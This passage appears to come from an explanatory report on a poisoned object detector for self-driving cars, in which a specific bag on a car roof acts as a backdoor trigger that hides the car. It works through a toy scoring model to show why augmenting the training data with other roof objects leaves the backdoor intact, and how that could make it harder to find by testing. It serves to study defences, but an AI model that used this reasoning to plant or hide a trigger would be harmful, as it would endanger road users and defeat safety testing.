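When all the added objects were box shapes like the bag, in three random sizes, the success rate was 72%. That was 5 points higher than in the first test, which divided the added objects equally among balls, cylinders and box shapes. The closer match to the bag may explain the improvement, but so may the number of examples, because the second test had three times as many box shapes if the total number of added scans stayed the same. A difference this small could also come from chance variation between training runs, and the researchers don't report repeated runs.

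A small extension of the worked example shows why such partial coverage leaves the backdoor working. Suppose the detector has one feature, *u*, for any object on a roof and another, *t*, for the bag alone:

*s* = *b* + *v* · *u* + *w* · *t*.

The training set has 1,000 plain cars with boxes, 100 cars with the bag and no box, and 100 cars with other roof objects and correct boxes. From the added cars, the detector learns that roof objects in general don't change whether a car gets a box, so *v* stays near zero. These cars don't affect *w*, because none of them carries the bag. With *b* = 4.6, *v* = 0 and *w* = −9.2, plain cars and cars with other objects score 0.99, while cars with the bag still score 0.01. The total loss at these weights is about 12 nats, and other weights can bring it close to zero. When the 100 added cars carried the bag itself, the score that minimized the loss for cars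 with the bag rose to 0.5.

Real features overlap. A cardboard box and a bag produce some of the same features, so training on one also changes the detector's response to the other. This would explain why augmentation helped at all.

Augmentation can also make the backdoor more specific. Without it, the detector missed the Honda in 76% of frames when a cardboard box or suitcase replaced the bag. After training with labelled boxes and suitcases, it might detect cars carrying those but still miss cars carrying the bag. That would reduce accidental activations but make the backdoor harder to find by testing common roof loads. A developer who uses both augmentation and such tests should therefore reserve some kinds of object for testing.

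Zhang and colleagues tested only one ratio of added to poisoned scans, so adding more scans might work better. They also don't report how augmentation affected recall on clean data or whether it helped against fake vehicles. Another untested option is to fine-tune the finished detector only on trusted scans with many roof objects. This would exclude the poisoned scans, which stayed in the training set in the original experiment and continued to reinforce the backdoor.
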